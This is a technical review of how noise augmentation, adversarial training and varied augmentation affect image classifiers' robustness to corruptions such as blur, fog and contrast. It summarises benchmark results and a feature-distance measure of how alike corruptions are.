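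(1 − g)²S + g²N

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best gain:

g = S/(S + N)

If the picture's energy falls as 1/f², where f is frequency, and the noise energy is 0.01 at every frequency, the best gains are as follows.

| Frequency f | Energy of the picture, S | Energy of the noise, N | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.00098 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

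The filter keeps the broadest waves almost intact and discards most of the finest ones, because the noise is equally strong at all frequencies and the fine waves were weaker to begin with. Doubling sigma quadruples the noise energy and lowers the frequency at which the gain is one half from 10 to 5. In this example, stronger training noise leaves less detail worth using, which agrees with the larger losses Ford and colleagues found when they raised the maximum sigma from 0.1 to 0.4.

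Unlike the linear filter in the example, a neural network is nonlinear, and its task is to name the subject rather than restore the picture. The example also explains the gains better than the losses. The filter would block most of a fine disturbance and let a broad one through, which suggests why the cloud in fog might do damage. Low contrast is harder to explain because it weakens broad and fine waves alike by the same factor, so the filter would only return a fainter picture.

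The failure on low contrast may also arise because a network trained on noise learns to disregard faint variation of any frequency. Such variation was often noise in its training pictures, and all variation in a low-contrast picture is faint. Neither Ford and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues test this.

### Tests with single waves and bands of noise

Real corruptions differ in many ways besides frequency, so Yin and colleagues also tested networks on artificial disturbances in which they could control it. The simplest is a single wave. They take a wave U of one frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1, and add it to a picture with a fixed strength s:

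X′ = X + r · s · U

where r is +1 or −1 at random, chosen separately for each colour channel. They measure the network's error on pictures disturbed in this way, then repeat the measurement for the other frequencies. The Fourier heat map shows the results as a square, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest towards the edges. Since every wave has the same strength, differences within the map can only come from frequency and direction.

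The CIFAR-10 experiment used a strength of 4 and 1,000 test pictures. Spread over the 32 × 32 pixels of one colour channel, a strength of 4 typically changes each pixel by about 0.125, on a scale where white is 1. The clean-trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the error at higher frequencies and raised it slightly at the lowest. The ImageNet heat maps, which used a strength of 15.7 and the whole validation set, show the same trade-off.

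So a network trained on clean images is far from robust at most frequencies. On ImageNet, adding a well-chosen wave of strength 15.7 can push accuracy below 30 per cent, and one of strength 24 can push it below 10 per cent while the subject stays recognisable. Noise training can therefore improve robustness a great deal at high frequencies, and there is little robustness to lose except at the lowest ones. This may be why its gains extend to so many corruptions.

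In another test, Yin and colleagues generated Gaussian noise, removed all frequencies outside a square band, and rescaled the rest to an L2 norm of 8. They centred the band on either the lowest or the highest frequency and varied its width. In the low-frequency band of width 3, which contains only the nine frequencies with at most one cycle in each direction, the network trained on clean images had less than half the error of the one trained on noise. In the high-frequency bands, the noise-trained network did far better.

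This test is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it changes only the frequency of the noise and keeps the total energy the same. It also weakens the idea that noise-trained networks merely ignore faint variation, since the low-frequency noise is strong. But the clean-trained network has a clear advantage only in a very narrow frequency band. The test shows that noise training can make a network more vulnerable to broad changes in brightness, but it doesn't establish greater vulnerability across the lower half of the spectrum.

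Yin and colleagues also placed filters in front of networks to bias them toward low or high frequencies. A filter that removed fine detail lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions but raised it on noise and blur.

A later paper gives evidence that the pattern extends to a method that needs no added noise. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture. In some networks they also penalised the total variation of the first layer's output, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. This discourages the network from passing on rapid fluctuations.

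With the penalty, average error on corrupted pictures fell from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent, but error on clean pictures rose from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent. The network improved on all high-frequency corruptions and got worse on low-frequency ones such as brightness, contrast and fog. Since the penalty acts on the network's features and not on its training pictures, the result supports the view that a reduced response to fine detail causes the trade-off, however that reduction comes about.

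### Accuracy on each corruption

The benchmark results show how far the pattern holds for realistic corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained the same type of network as Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a maximum noise sigma of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, and the change rounded to whole percentage points.

| Tested on | Clean-trained baseline | Gaussian augmentation | Change |
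|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | +29 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | +25 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | +24 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | +21 |
| Pixelate | 73.2 | 89.8 | +17 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | +11 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | +6 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | +3 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | +1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | −1 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 84.3 | −2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | −2 |
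| Clean pictures | 96.3 | 93.7 | −3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | −4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | −18 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | −25 |

The large gains on shot, speckle and impulse noise show that training on one corruption can help with similar ones. The gains on glass blur, pixelate and JPEG are stronger evidence of a more general effect, because none of these adds random values to the pixels, though all three disturb fine detail, as the hypothesis requires. The results are also evidence against the strict view that training on one corruption helps only with that corruption, since the network trained only on Gaussian noise, which is not among the corruptions listed here.

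Most of the losses are small, and the decline in accuracy on clean pictures accounts for much of them. For example, the clean-trained network scores 11.7 points lower on defocus blur than on clean pictures, and the noise-trained network scores 10.0 points lower. By that measure, noise training made the network slightly less sensitive to defocus blur, even though its accuracy on it fell. The network became much more sensitive only to fog, where the gap from clean accuracy grew from 6 to 22 points, and to contrast, where it grew from 14 to 37.

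Two parts of the table fit the hypothesis less well. The blurs all act mainly on fine detail, but the results range from a gain of 24 points on glass blur to a loss of 4 on motion blur. Brightening a picture shifts most of its pixels in the same direction, which is about as low in frequency as a change can be. A network that depends on low frequencies should do worse on brightened pictures, but the loss is no larger than on clean ones. The brightness changes in CIFAR-10-C are mild, so they may be too weak to reveal a problem.

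Ford and colleagues report 92.2 per cent accuracy on contrast for their clean-trained network, ten points more than Yin and colleagues, although the two papers nearly agree on fog. This difference is unexplained. The loss on contrast is 33 points in one paper and 25 in the other, so it is large in both, but its exact size is uncertain.

To express the relation between frequency and transfer as a number, Yin and colleagues calculated the share of each corruption's energy that lies at high frequencies:

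share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The double bars stand for the norm. H is a filter that keeps the frequencies with at least three cycles both across and down the picture, which are 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32. White noise would have a share of about 71 per cent. The measure is somewhat crude, because fine stripes that are exactly vertical have no cycles down the picture and so count as low-frequency.

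They averaged each corruption's high-frequency share over all validation images and severities, then plotted it against the change in accuracy. For Gaussian augmentation, the fitted line slopes upward, so accuracy tends to improve more on corruptions with a larger high-frequency share. With only 15 corruptions, several of them closely related, the line summarizes the benchmark but doesn't establish a general rule. Much of its slope must also come from fog and contrast, the only corruptions with large losses.

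### Adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the same two corruptions. At each step, an attack algorithm computes new adversarial noise for each training picture, and the network trains on the altered pictures. This noise isn't random or visible as grain, so the results wouldn't obviously resemble those of noise training.

Ford and colleagues had a geometrical reason to expect a connection. For a linear classifier, the misclassified versions of a picture all lie beyond a flat boundary in the space of possible pictures. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ carries the picture across this boundary with probability μ, the distance to the boundary is

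d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a sigma of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. An error rate of only 1 per cent in noise therefore implies that an attacker can find an error very close to the clean picture. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured the two quantities for several of them, most pictures came close to the formula. Training that moves the boundary away should thus help against both noise and attacks.

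On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and helped more with blur than Gaussian augmentation did. But at the highest severity, it reduced accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent on contrast and from 76.6 to 44.2 per cent on fog. Yin and colleagues report average accuracies across severities of 72.6 per cent on fog, a loss of 17 points, and 77.0 per cent on contrast, a loss of 5. The adversarially trained network also lost 9 points on clean pictures, so on their figures only the average loss on fog is a sign of a special weakness.

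The heat map of the adversarially trained network resembles that of the noise-trained one, with much lower error at high frequencies and slightly higher error at the lowest. The attack algorithm's changes to images had energy spread over all frequencies when it attacked the clean-trained network, but mostly at low frequencies, much as in natural images, when it attacked the adversarially trained one, as one would expect if that network had become hard to fool with fine detail.

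The losses are even larger on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 4.6 per cent accuracy on fog and 9.3 per cent on contrast, compared with 49.1 and 42.8 per cent for an ordinary one. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also scored below 10 per cent on both corruptions.

But these networks do not show the gains that the frequency hypothesis predicts. The ResNet-152 was no better on Gaussian noise, at 35.2 per cent against 35.7, and much worse on defocus blur, at 22.1 per cent against 45.1. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training on ImageNet lowers accuracy in general; the ResNet-50 scored about 15 points lower on clean pictures than its ordinary counterpart. The comparison is also imperfect, because other groups had trained the networks and the ResNet-152 had an extra layer for removing noise. The ImageNet results confirm the losses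 on fog and contrast but give little support to the claim that adversarial training improves accuracy on high-frequency corruptions.

### More varied augmentation

Training on noise with the same frequency content as fog lowered accuracy on fog below that of a model trained on clean pictures. Adding low-frequency noise had seemed the obvious remedy if noise training fails because it protects only part of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues instead trained on many different changes to the pictures, so that no single kind of information is always reliable or always damaged.

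They used AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that an automated search selected for raising accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test corruptions. The table compares this reduced version with Gaussian augmentation on selected CIFAR-10-C corruptions, in per cent.

| Tested on | Clean-trained baseline | Gaussian augmentation | AutoAugment |
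|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| Pixelate | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |

AutoAugment raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all but pixelate, and its average accuracy of 86 per cent was the highest of the methods compared. It gained much less than Gaussian augmentation on shot noise, but it avoided the losses on fog and contrast and did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Robustness to noise can therefore improve without these losses, at least when the gains are moderate. No network in this comparison matched the noise-trained network on shot noise while keeping the baseline's accuracy on fog.

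The 13-point gain on contrast should be read with caution, because other operations may have a similar effect even after the one called "contrast" is removed. Rusak and colleagues raise this problem for AugMix, which takes its operations from AutoAugment. One of these, posterize, reduces the number of distinct colour values, and they point out that the resulting pictures look much like those with JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues do not present AutoAugment as a full solution. Their heat map shows that the network trained with it is less robust than the baseline at some frequencies, and they doubt that augmentation alone will be enough.

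Saikia and colleagues accept that each network will have this trade-off, so they combine two. Their high-frequency expert trains on noise and blur, with the penalty on total variation, and their low-frequency expert trains on contrast changes. Both also train on more varied augmentation, such as AugMix. The system averages the experts' predictions instead of weighting them with a gating network, as Dodge and Karam did, because learning how to combine them improved results too little to justify the added complexity. Saikia and colleagues report better accuracy on both corrupted and clean pictures. However, the experts train on Gaussian noise and contrast, which are also in ImageNet-C, so the scores on those two corruptions do not measure transfer.

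## The case that well-tuned noise training helps most other corruptions

A network trained on Gaussian noise need not lose much on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues trained one that improved on twelve of the fifteen corruption types in ImageNet-C, stayed level on brightness and contrast, and lost 2 points on fog. They attribute earlier disappointing results to badly chosen noise. They argue that a network trained on very strong noise fits that particular noise, while very weak noise leaves the images too similar to clean ones. They think noise of intermediate strength protects well against many kinds of corruption.

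### Tuning the noise strength

They fine-tuned a clean-trained ResNet-50 for 30 to 90 passes through the data, until its results settled. With half of every batch kept clean, training minimised

½ · E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ½ · E[ℓ(f(clip(x + δ)), y)]

where x is a picture, y its category, f the network, δ Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma, and E an average over the training data and the noise. The loss ℓ is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability. The first term protects accuracy on clean pictures, which fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. Training from scratch with noise, for 120 passes, gave worse results.

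Rusak and colleagues tuned sigma, choosing from nine values. Accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked at a sigma of about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in the benchmark. They also tried mixtures of several sigmas. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the noise column averages their figures for the three noise types.

| Training | Clean pictures | All 15 types | Three noise types | Other twelve types |
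|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 58 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, five sigmas from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65 | 45.2 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 54 | 44.5 |

The mixture uses the same five sigmas as the benchmark's Gaussian noise, so the network trained on it is the specialist. It beats the network trained on a single sigma by 7 points on the noise types but loses to it by about 2 on everything else. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) recommends varying sigma, because a network may memorise noise of one fixed scale and then do badly on other noise. The two findings are compatible, since a mixture seems to work better against noise and a single well-chosen sigma against other corruptions.

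Rusak and colleagues chose a sigma of 0.5 by comparing candidates on ImageNet-C itself, so the winning score is slightly inflated. The effect is probably small, because there were few candidates and accuracy changes slowly near the peak. With InceptionV3, another standard network, they got 49.5 per cent at a sigma of 0.4 and 50.2 at 0.5.

### Where the ten points come from

The overall gain of 10.2 points overstates the transfer, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and two others closely resemble it. These three noise types account for about 6.3 points of the gain and the other twelve corruptions for about 3.8 (the missing tenth is due to rounding). The next table gives accuracy in per cent for each corruption, sorted within each group by the gain from training on Gaussian noise, largest first.

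| Tested on | Clean-trained baseline | Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 49 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 58 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 55 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 32 |
| Pixelate | 45 | 55 | 49 |
| JPEG | 53 | 62 | 58 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 41 |
| Elastic | 45 | 50 | 47 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 40 |
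| Snow | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 46 |

Outside the noise types, nine corruptions improve, two do not change and one gets worse. This is good evidence against the view that training on one corruption helps only with that corruption. It is weaker evidence against the frequency hypothesis, because glass blur, pixelate and JPEG gain most and fog and contrast do worst, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yin and colleagues. The losses differ in size from those experiments, where accuracy fell by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast.

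Speckle noise allows a cleaner test because it is not among the fifteen types. After only ten passes of speckle training, accuracy over all fifteen reached 46.4 per cent, a gain of 7.2 points. Most of the gain comes from the three types that are also noise. On the other twelve, the average gain is 2.2 points. Among the blurs, the gain is 5 points on glass blur, 4 on defocus, 1 on motion and zero on zoom.

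In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tested a speckle-trained ResNet-50 on photographs with real blur. Its error was 56.9 per cent, against 58.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so a small benefit extends beyond computer-generated blur. The corruption errors match those of Rusak and colleagues for each corruption type, which suggests that both groups tested the same network. The paper is therefore not an independent replication of the benchmark result.

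### Other networks and other pictures

The results for InceptionV3 support this position somewhat better than those for ResNet-50. Training with noise at a sigma of 0.5 raised InceptionV3's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 41.6 to 50.2 per cent, with gains on fog (from 42.2 to 43.6) and contrast (from 41.0 to 43.3). Noise training therefore does not always reduce accuracy on fog, even on photographs.

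On MNIST-C the best sigma was again about 0.5, and average accuracy rose from 86.9 to 92.4 per cent. About half of this gain comes from fog, where accuracy rose from 50 to 91 per cent. This reverses the CIFAR-10 result for fog, but it may be weak evidence about photographs. Handwritten digits are nearly white on black, so their shapes probably remain much easier to make out through a haze.

The best sigma depends on the pictures. On CIFAR-10, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) compared sigmas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found the best balance at 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.5, the network's loss on clean pictures increased, especially when much of the training set was noisy. One likely reason is picture size, because an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 pixels across has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a network can average out far more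 noise over the same part of the scene. The experiment did not test other corruptions such as blur or fog, so it doesn't show which sigma transfers best.

The best type of noise may depend on the network. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They added noise to every picture for one pass through the training set, then returned to clean pictures for several passes, rather than mixing clean and noisy pictures in each batch. Both networks improved on ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 more with impulse noise and the transformer more with Gaussian noise.

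Wiemann and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why noise might help with more than noise. Let L(x) be the network's loss on a picture x. For weak Gaussian noise δ, a second-order approximation gives

E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal. The first-order term disappears because the noise averages zero, and the terms that link different pixels disappear because the noise is independent. Training on noise therefore penalises a loss that curves upwards sharply around a training picture. A flatter loss should make the network less sensitive to small changes of many kinds.

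This argument suits weak noise much better than the noise that worked best for Rusak and colleagues, which had a sigma of 0.5. That is far too large for the approximation to be reliable. Clipping also stops the noise from averaging zero, so a white pixel ends up with an average value of about 0.8. The calculation makes broad transfer plausible but does not explain why stronger noise produced more of it.

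### Noise from a trained generator

If Gaussian noise helps this much, harder noise might help more. Rusak and colleagues looked for it with adversarial noise training, in which a small second network, the generator, learns the noise that most confuses the classifier. The two networks pursue opposite goals:

min over θ, max over φ of E[ℓ(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖₂ = ε

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the generator's. The generator turns Gaussian noise into the new noise δ, which is then scaled to a fixed size ε. Without that limit, the generator could make the noise strong enough to hide the image.

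The generator does not take the image as input. The first version also applies the same rule to each pixel separately, so the noise has no spatial pattern and the generator can only change how often small and large noise values occur. These limits make it much weaker than an ordinary adversarial attack.

Training alternates between the classifier and the noise generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30 per cent gets noise from the current generator, and 20 per cent gets noise from earlier ones so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. Rusak and colleagues also start a new generator three times per pass through the data, in case the old one is stuck on one kind of noise. Leaving out the earlier generators lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 2 points.

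To measure resistance, they increased the noise on each test picture until the network made a mistake, then took the median noise size across the pictures. A larger median means a more robust network.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian noise, five sigmas | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 |
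| Adversarial noise, uncorrelated | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

The first two columns are almost identical, so resistance to Gaussian noise carries over almost completely to uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, reported a failure to transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. The mixture of five sigmas resists Gaussian noise nearly as well as adversarial noise training does, but it protects less against adversarial noise than the single sigma does. The mixture is also less accurate on corruptions other than noise, so it seems to have specialised more.

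Adversarial noise training reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C and 47.7 per cent on the twelve corruption types other than noise. The second figure is only 0.6 points higher than with plain Gaussian noise training. Changing the number of layers in the noise generator changed the non-noise accuracy by up to 1.1 points, so the advantage is too small to rely on. Most of the gain over Gaussian noise training is on the noise types.

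In the second version, one layer of the generator combines each pixel's input with those of its eight neighbours, so neighbouring pixels receive related noise that forms clumps up to three pixels across. Snowflakes also cover several adjacent pixels, a pattern that independent noise hardly ever produces. Accuracy on snow was 33 per cent for the clean-trained network, 36 with uncorrelated adversarial noise and 39 with correlated adversarial noise. Rusak and colleagues attribute the improvement to the resemblance between the clumps and snowflakes.

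The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the correlated noise was also smaller (70 instead of 135) to keep the task about equally hard for the classifier. The correlated noise was worse for defocus blur (44 per cent against 47) and zoom blur (38 against 40), and the average over the twelve types fell slightly, to 47.0.

Larger gains came from adding stylised pictures, training photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings. With these, correlated adversarial noise reached 50.6 per cent on the twelve types. Plain Gaussian noise with stylised pictures did equally well, to within rounding, and both reached 48 per cent on snow. The Gaussian combination also reached 57 per cent on fog and 53 on contrast, far above the baseline. Once the training set was this varied, the noise generator gave no further benefit outside the noise types.

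### Noise in part of the picture

Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square, which leaves some clean information in every picture. Lopes, Yin and colleagues designed it as a compromise between Gaussian noise and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture (*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, 2019). Cutout tends to improve accuracy on clean pictures but not robustness, and Gaussian noise does the reverse. If the patch covers the whole picture, the method is ordinary Gaussian augmentation, while extremely strong noise in a small patch destroys its contents much as Cutout does.

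For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the patch was up to 250 pixels wide and the noise had a sigma of up to 1.0. Lopes and colleagues chose these settings by testing on Gaussian noise rather than the full benchmark, and they required a minimum accuracy on clean pictures.

They report mean corruption error, which is easiest to compare with Rusak and colleagues' results when both use AlexNet as the reference and the benchmark's stored JPEG files. In the table, a score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. For Rusak and colleagues, the last column is an average of their figures for each type.

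| Experiment | Training | Clean accuracy | Error, all types | Error, without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues | Clean pictures | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Lopes and colleagues | Gaussian noise | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Lopes and colleagues | Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Rusak and colleagues | Clean pictures | 76.1 | 77 | 76 |
| Rusak and colleagues | Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | 75.9 | 64 | 69 |

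Patch Gaussian did better than noise over the whole picture in Lopes and colleagues' experiment. It also lowered the error on fog (from 58.9 to 56.6) and contrast (from 74.8 to 71.4), whereas whole-picture noise raised both slightly. On pictures reduced to their fine detail, networks trained with Patch Gaussian kept about the same accuracy as the baseline, while those trained with whole-picture noise did not. Leaving part of each picture clean apparently lets the network keep using fine detail, which whole-picture noise discourages.

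Even so, the tuned whole-picture noise of Rusak and colleagues reduced error on the non-noise corruptions by about 6.5 points, compared with 2.7 for Patch Gaussian. The training differed in several ways, so this does not show that patches are worse. Patch Gaussian did better with a larger network, ResNet-200, where the same error fell from 68.6 to 63.4.

### Comparison with specialists

Whether noise training is a "strong general defence" depends on how much of the lost accuracy it recovers. On the twelve other corruption types, the clean-trained ResNet-50 is 33.8 points less accurate than on clean pictures, and training with noise at a sigma of 0.5 closes 14 per cent of that gap. On Gaussian noise, the specialist trained on the five benchmark strengths closes about 80 per cent of the corresponding gap.

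Rusak and colleagues trained no blur specialists, so their results give no recovered share for blur. The experiments of Vasiljevic and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Fine-tuning on sharp and strongly defocused pictures closed about 90 per cent of the gap on the same defocus, whereas training on Gaussian noise closed 22 per cent of the gap on defocus blur in ImageNet-C. The networks and scoring differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a difference. Noise training is a useful addition when the corruption cannot be predicted, but if the camera is known to produce blur, it is a poor substitute for training on blurred pictures.

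A measure by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, includes the specialist directly. If S(A → B) is the recovered share, calculated after dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on clean pictures, their score is

O(A, B) = max{0, ½ · [S(A → B) + S(B → A)]}

The overlap score for two corruptions equals 1 when they are the same and 0 when, on average, training on one does not help with the other. Networks were trained on each ImageNet-C corruption in turn, with half of every batch clean. The noise types overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelate and JPEG overlapped significantly as a group. This supports transfer from noise to blur, although the score averages both directions and could hide a difference between them.

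Laugros and colleagues also tested the network trained on correlated adversarial noise. Its error, relative to AlexNet's, fell by 21 points on a group containing the noises, the blurs and pixelate, but by only 5 points on the other seven types. The gap is smaller without the noise types, since the error on the blurs and pixelate fell by an average of 8 points by Rusak and colleagues' figures.

The same network did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on two corruptions from outside the benchmark. Relative error rose from 53 to 58 on one that covers the edges of the picture with a uniform grey, and from 63 to 71 on one that hides a square region. Both remove part of the picture completely, whereas noise leaves some trace of the subject almost everywhere, so training on noise evidently did not prepare the network for missing regions.

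## The case that transfer depends on how alike two corruptions are

Networks trained on noise do poorly on images with hidden regions, which suggests that transfer depends on how alike the two corruptions are. Mintun and colleagues make a more general argument that training helps with a test corruption to the extent that some of the training images resemble images with that corruption, whether or not the training and test corruptions have the same name.

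Their opening example is motion blur on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks on images made by overlaying randomly transformed copies of each training picture, using one kind of transformation per network. Networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies did much better on motion blur than a baseline trained on clean pictures, although no training picture contained motion blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the baseline. The likely reason is that overlaid shifted copies of a picture look much like a picture from a moving camera.

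### Measuring likeness in a network's features

Mintun and colleagues measure how alike two transformations are by comparing their effects on a network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, which determine the category it predicts. Comparing pixels would work poorly, because two samples of Gaussian noise differ at nearly every pixel yet have practically the same effect on a classifier. For CIFAR-10, they take the features from a 40-layer Wide ResNet trained with only the usual cropping and mirroring. A network trained on the transformations under study might have learned to ignore them, which would make the distances misleading.

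Let h(x) be the features of picture x. A transformation t, such as a blur of a particular length and direction, has the feature shift

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Averaging over pictures removes much of what is specific to each one and leaves the typical effect of the transformation. The average uses the same 100 pictures for every transformation, so a difference between two shifts cannot come from the choice of pictures.

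A corruption such as motion blur varies at random from picture to picture. Mintun and colleagues draw 100 versions of it at a given severity and average their shifts to get the corruption's centre, μ. They then draw 100,000 transformations from the training augmentation, calculate the shift of each, and keep the one closest to the centre:

minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − μ‖

Here a runs over the sampled training transformations, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance typically varies by about 5 per cent between random draws.

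### Why the nearest sample counts

A more obvious measure, the distance between the average training shift and the average corruption shift, barely changes when a small share of the training pictures has the corruption. In a simple example that is not from the paper, there are only two features. Impulse noise shifts them by (2, 0), and motion blur shifts them by (0, 2). If a share q of the training pictures has impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, the average training shift is (2q, 2(1 − q)), and its distance from impulse noise is 2.83(1 − q). This distance is 2.69 at a share of 5 per cent, compared with 2.83 when no picture has impulse noise. The nearest sample, however, is at distance zero as long as any training picture has impulse noise.

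Mintun and colleagues trained networks on real mixtures of these two corruptions. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew linearly, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. The minimal sample distance followed the error. They suggest that networks are good at memorising rare examples, so a few pictures with impulse noise are enough to keep the error low.

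An experiment with AugMix supports this on a more realistic training set. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, ranked them by their distance from the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 transformations chosen at random worked as well as ordinary AugMix training, which would produce around 5 million. Training on the 100 or so closest transformations worked about 1 percentage point better than ordinary AugMix, while training on the farthest ones did about 5 points worse. Having some similar transformations in the training set evidently matters more than how often they appear. Because the ranking uses the test corruptions, it is useful for studying AugMix but would not be a fair way to train a network for the benchmark.

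When the corruption can't be predicted, it therefore helps to add new kinds of transformation, because each may bring the training set close to a corruption it did not cover before. Each addition makes the existing transformations rarer, but this does little harm.

### The test on 512 training schemes

To test whether distance predicts error, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network on each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, including the one with no transformations. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked these training schemes by minimal sample distance and by error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for features from the Wide ResNet and from VGG-19, a network with a different design.

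| Corruption | Wide ResNet features | VGG-19 features |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
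| Pixelate | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the Wide ResNet features, the correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. None of the nine transformations is a noise or a blur, so these results concern similarity between transformations and corruptions with different names.

The 512 schemes all draw on the same nine transformations, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. A scheme with more transformations is also more likely to come close to any given corruption. So if varied training improved robustness for a reason unrelated to similarity, distance and error would still both fall as transformations were added.

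Some pairs make that explanation less convincing. Solarize, which inverts part of the brightness range, brings a training scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Horizontal shifts do the opposite. Mintun and colleagues point out that solarize and impulse noise both add bright pixels to the picture, and that overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. In the motion-blur experiment, geometric transformations likewise reduced errors, while colour changes did not.

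The measure also gives sensible results for published methods. Patch Gaussian is close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur. Glass blur randomly swaps nearby pixels, so it affects these networks more like noise than like a blur. This fits the large gains on glass blur that Yin and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues obtained from Gaussian noise. AutoAugment is close to contrast and defocus blur because it includes contrast and blurring operations, which Mintun and colleagues deliberately left in for this comparison.

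### Where the distance fails

Brightness has the lowest correlation. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the features represent brightness poorly, since it is a single simple property that varies a lot between ordinary pictures. The errors on brightness also lie within a few percentage points of one another, so small random differences between training runs could change their ranking.

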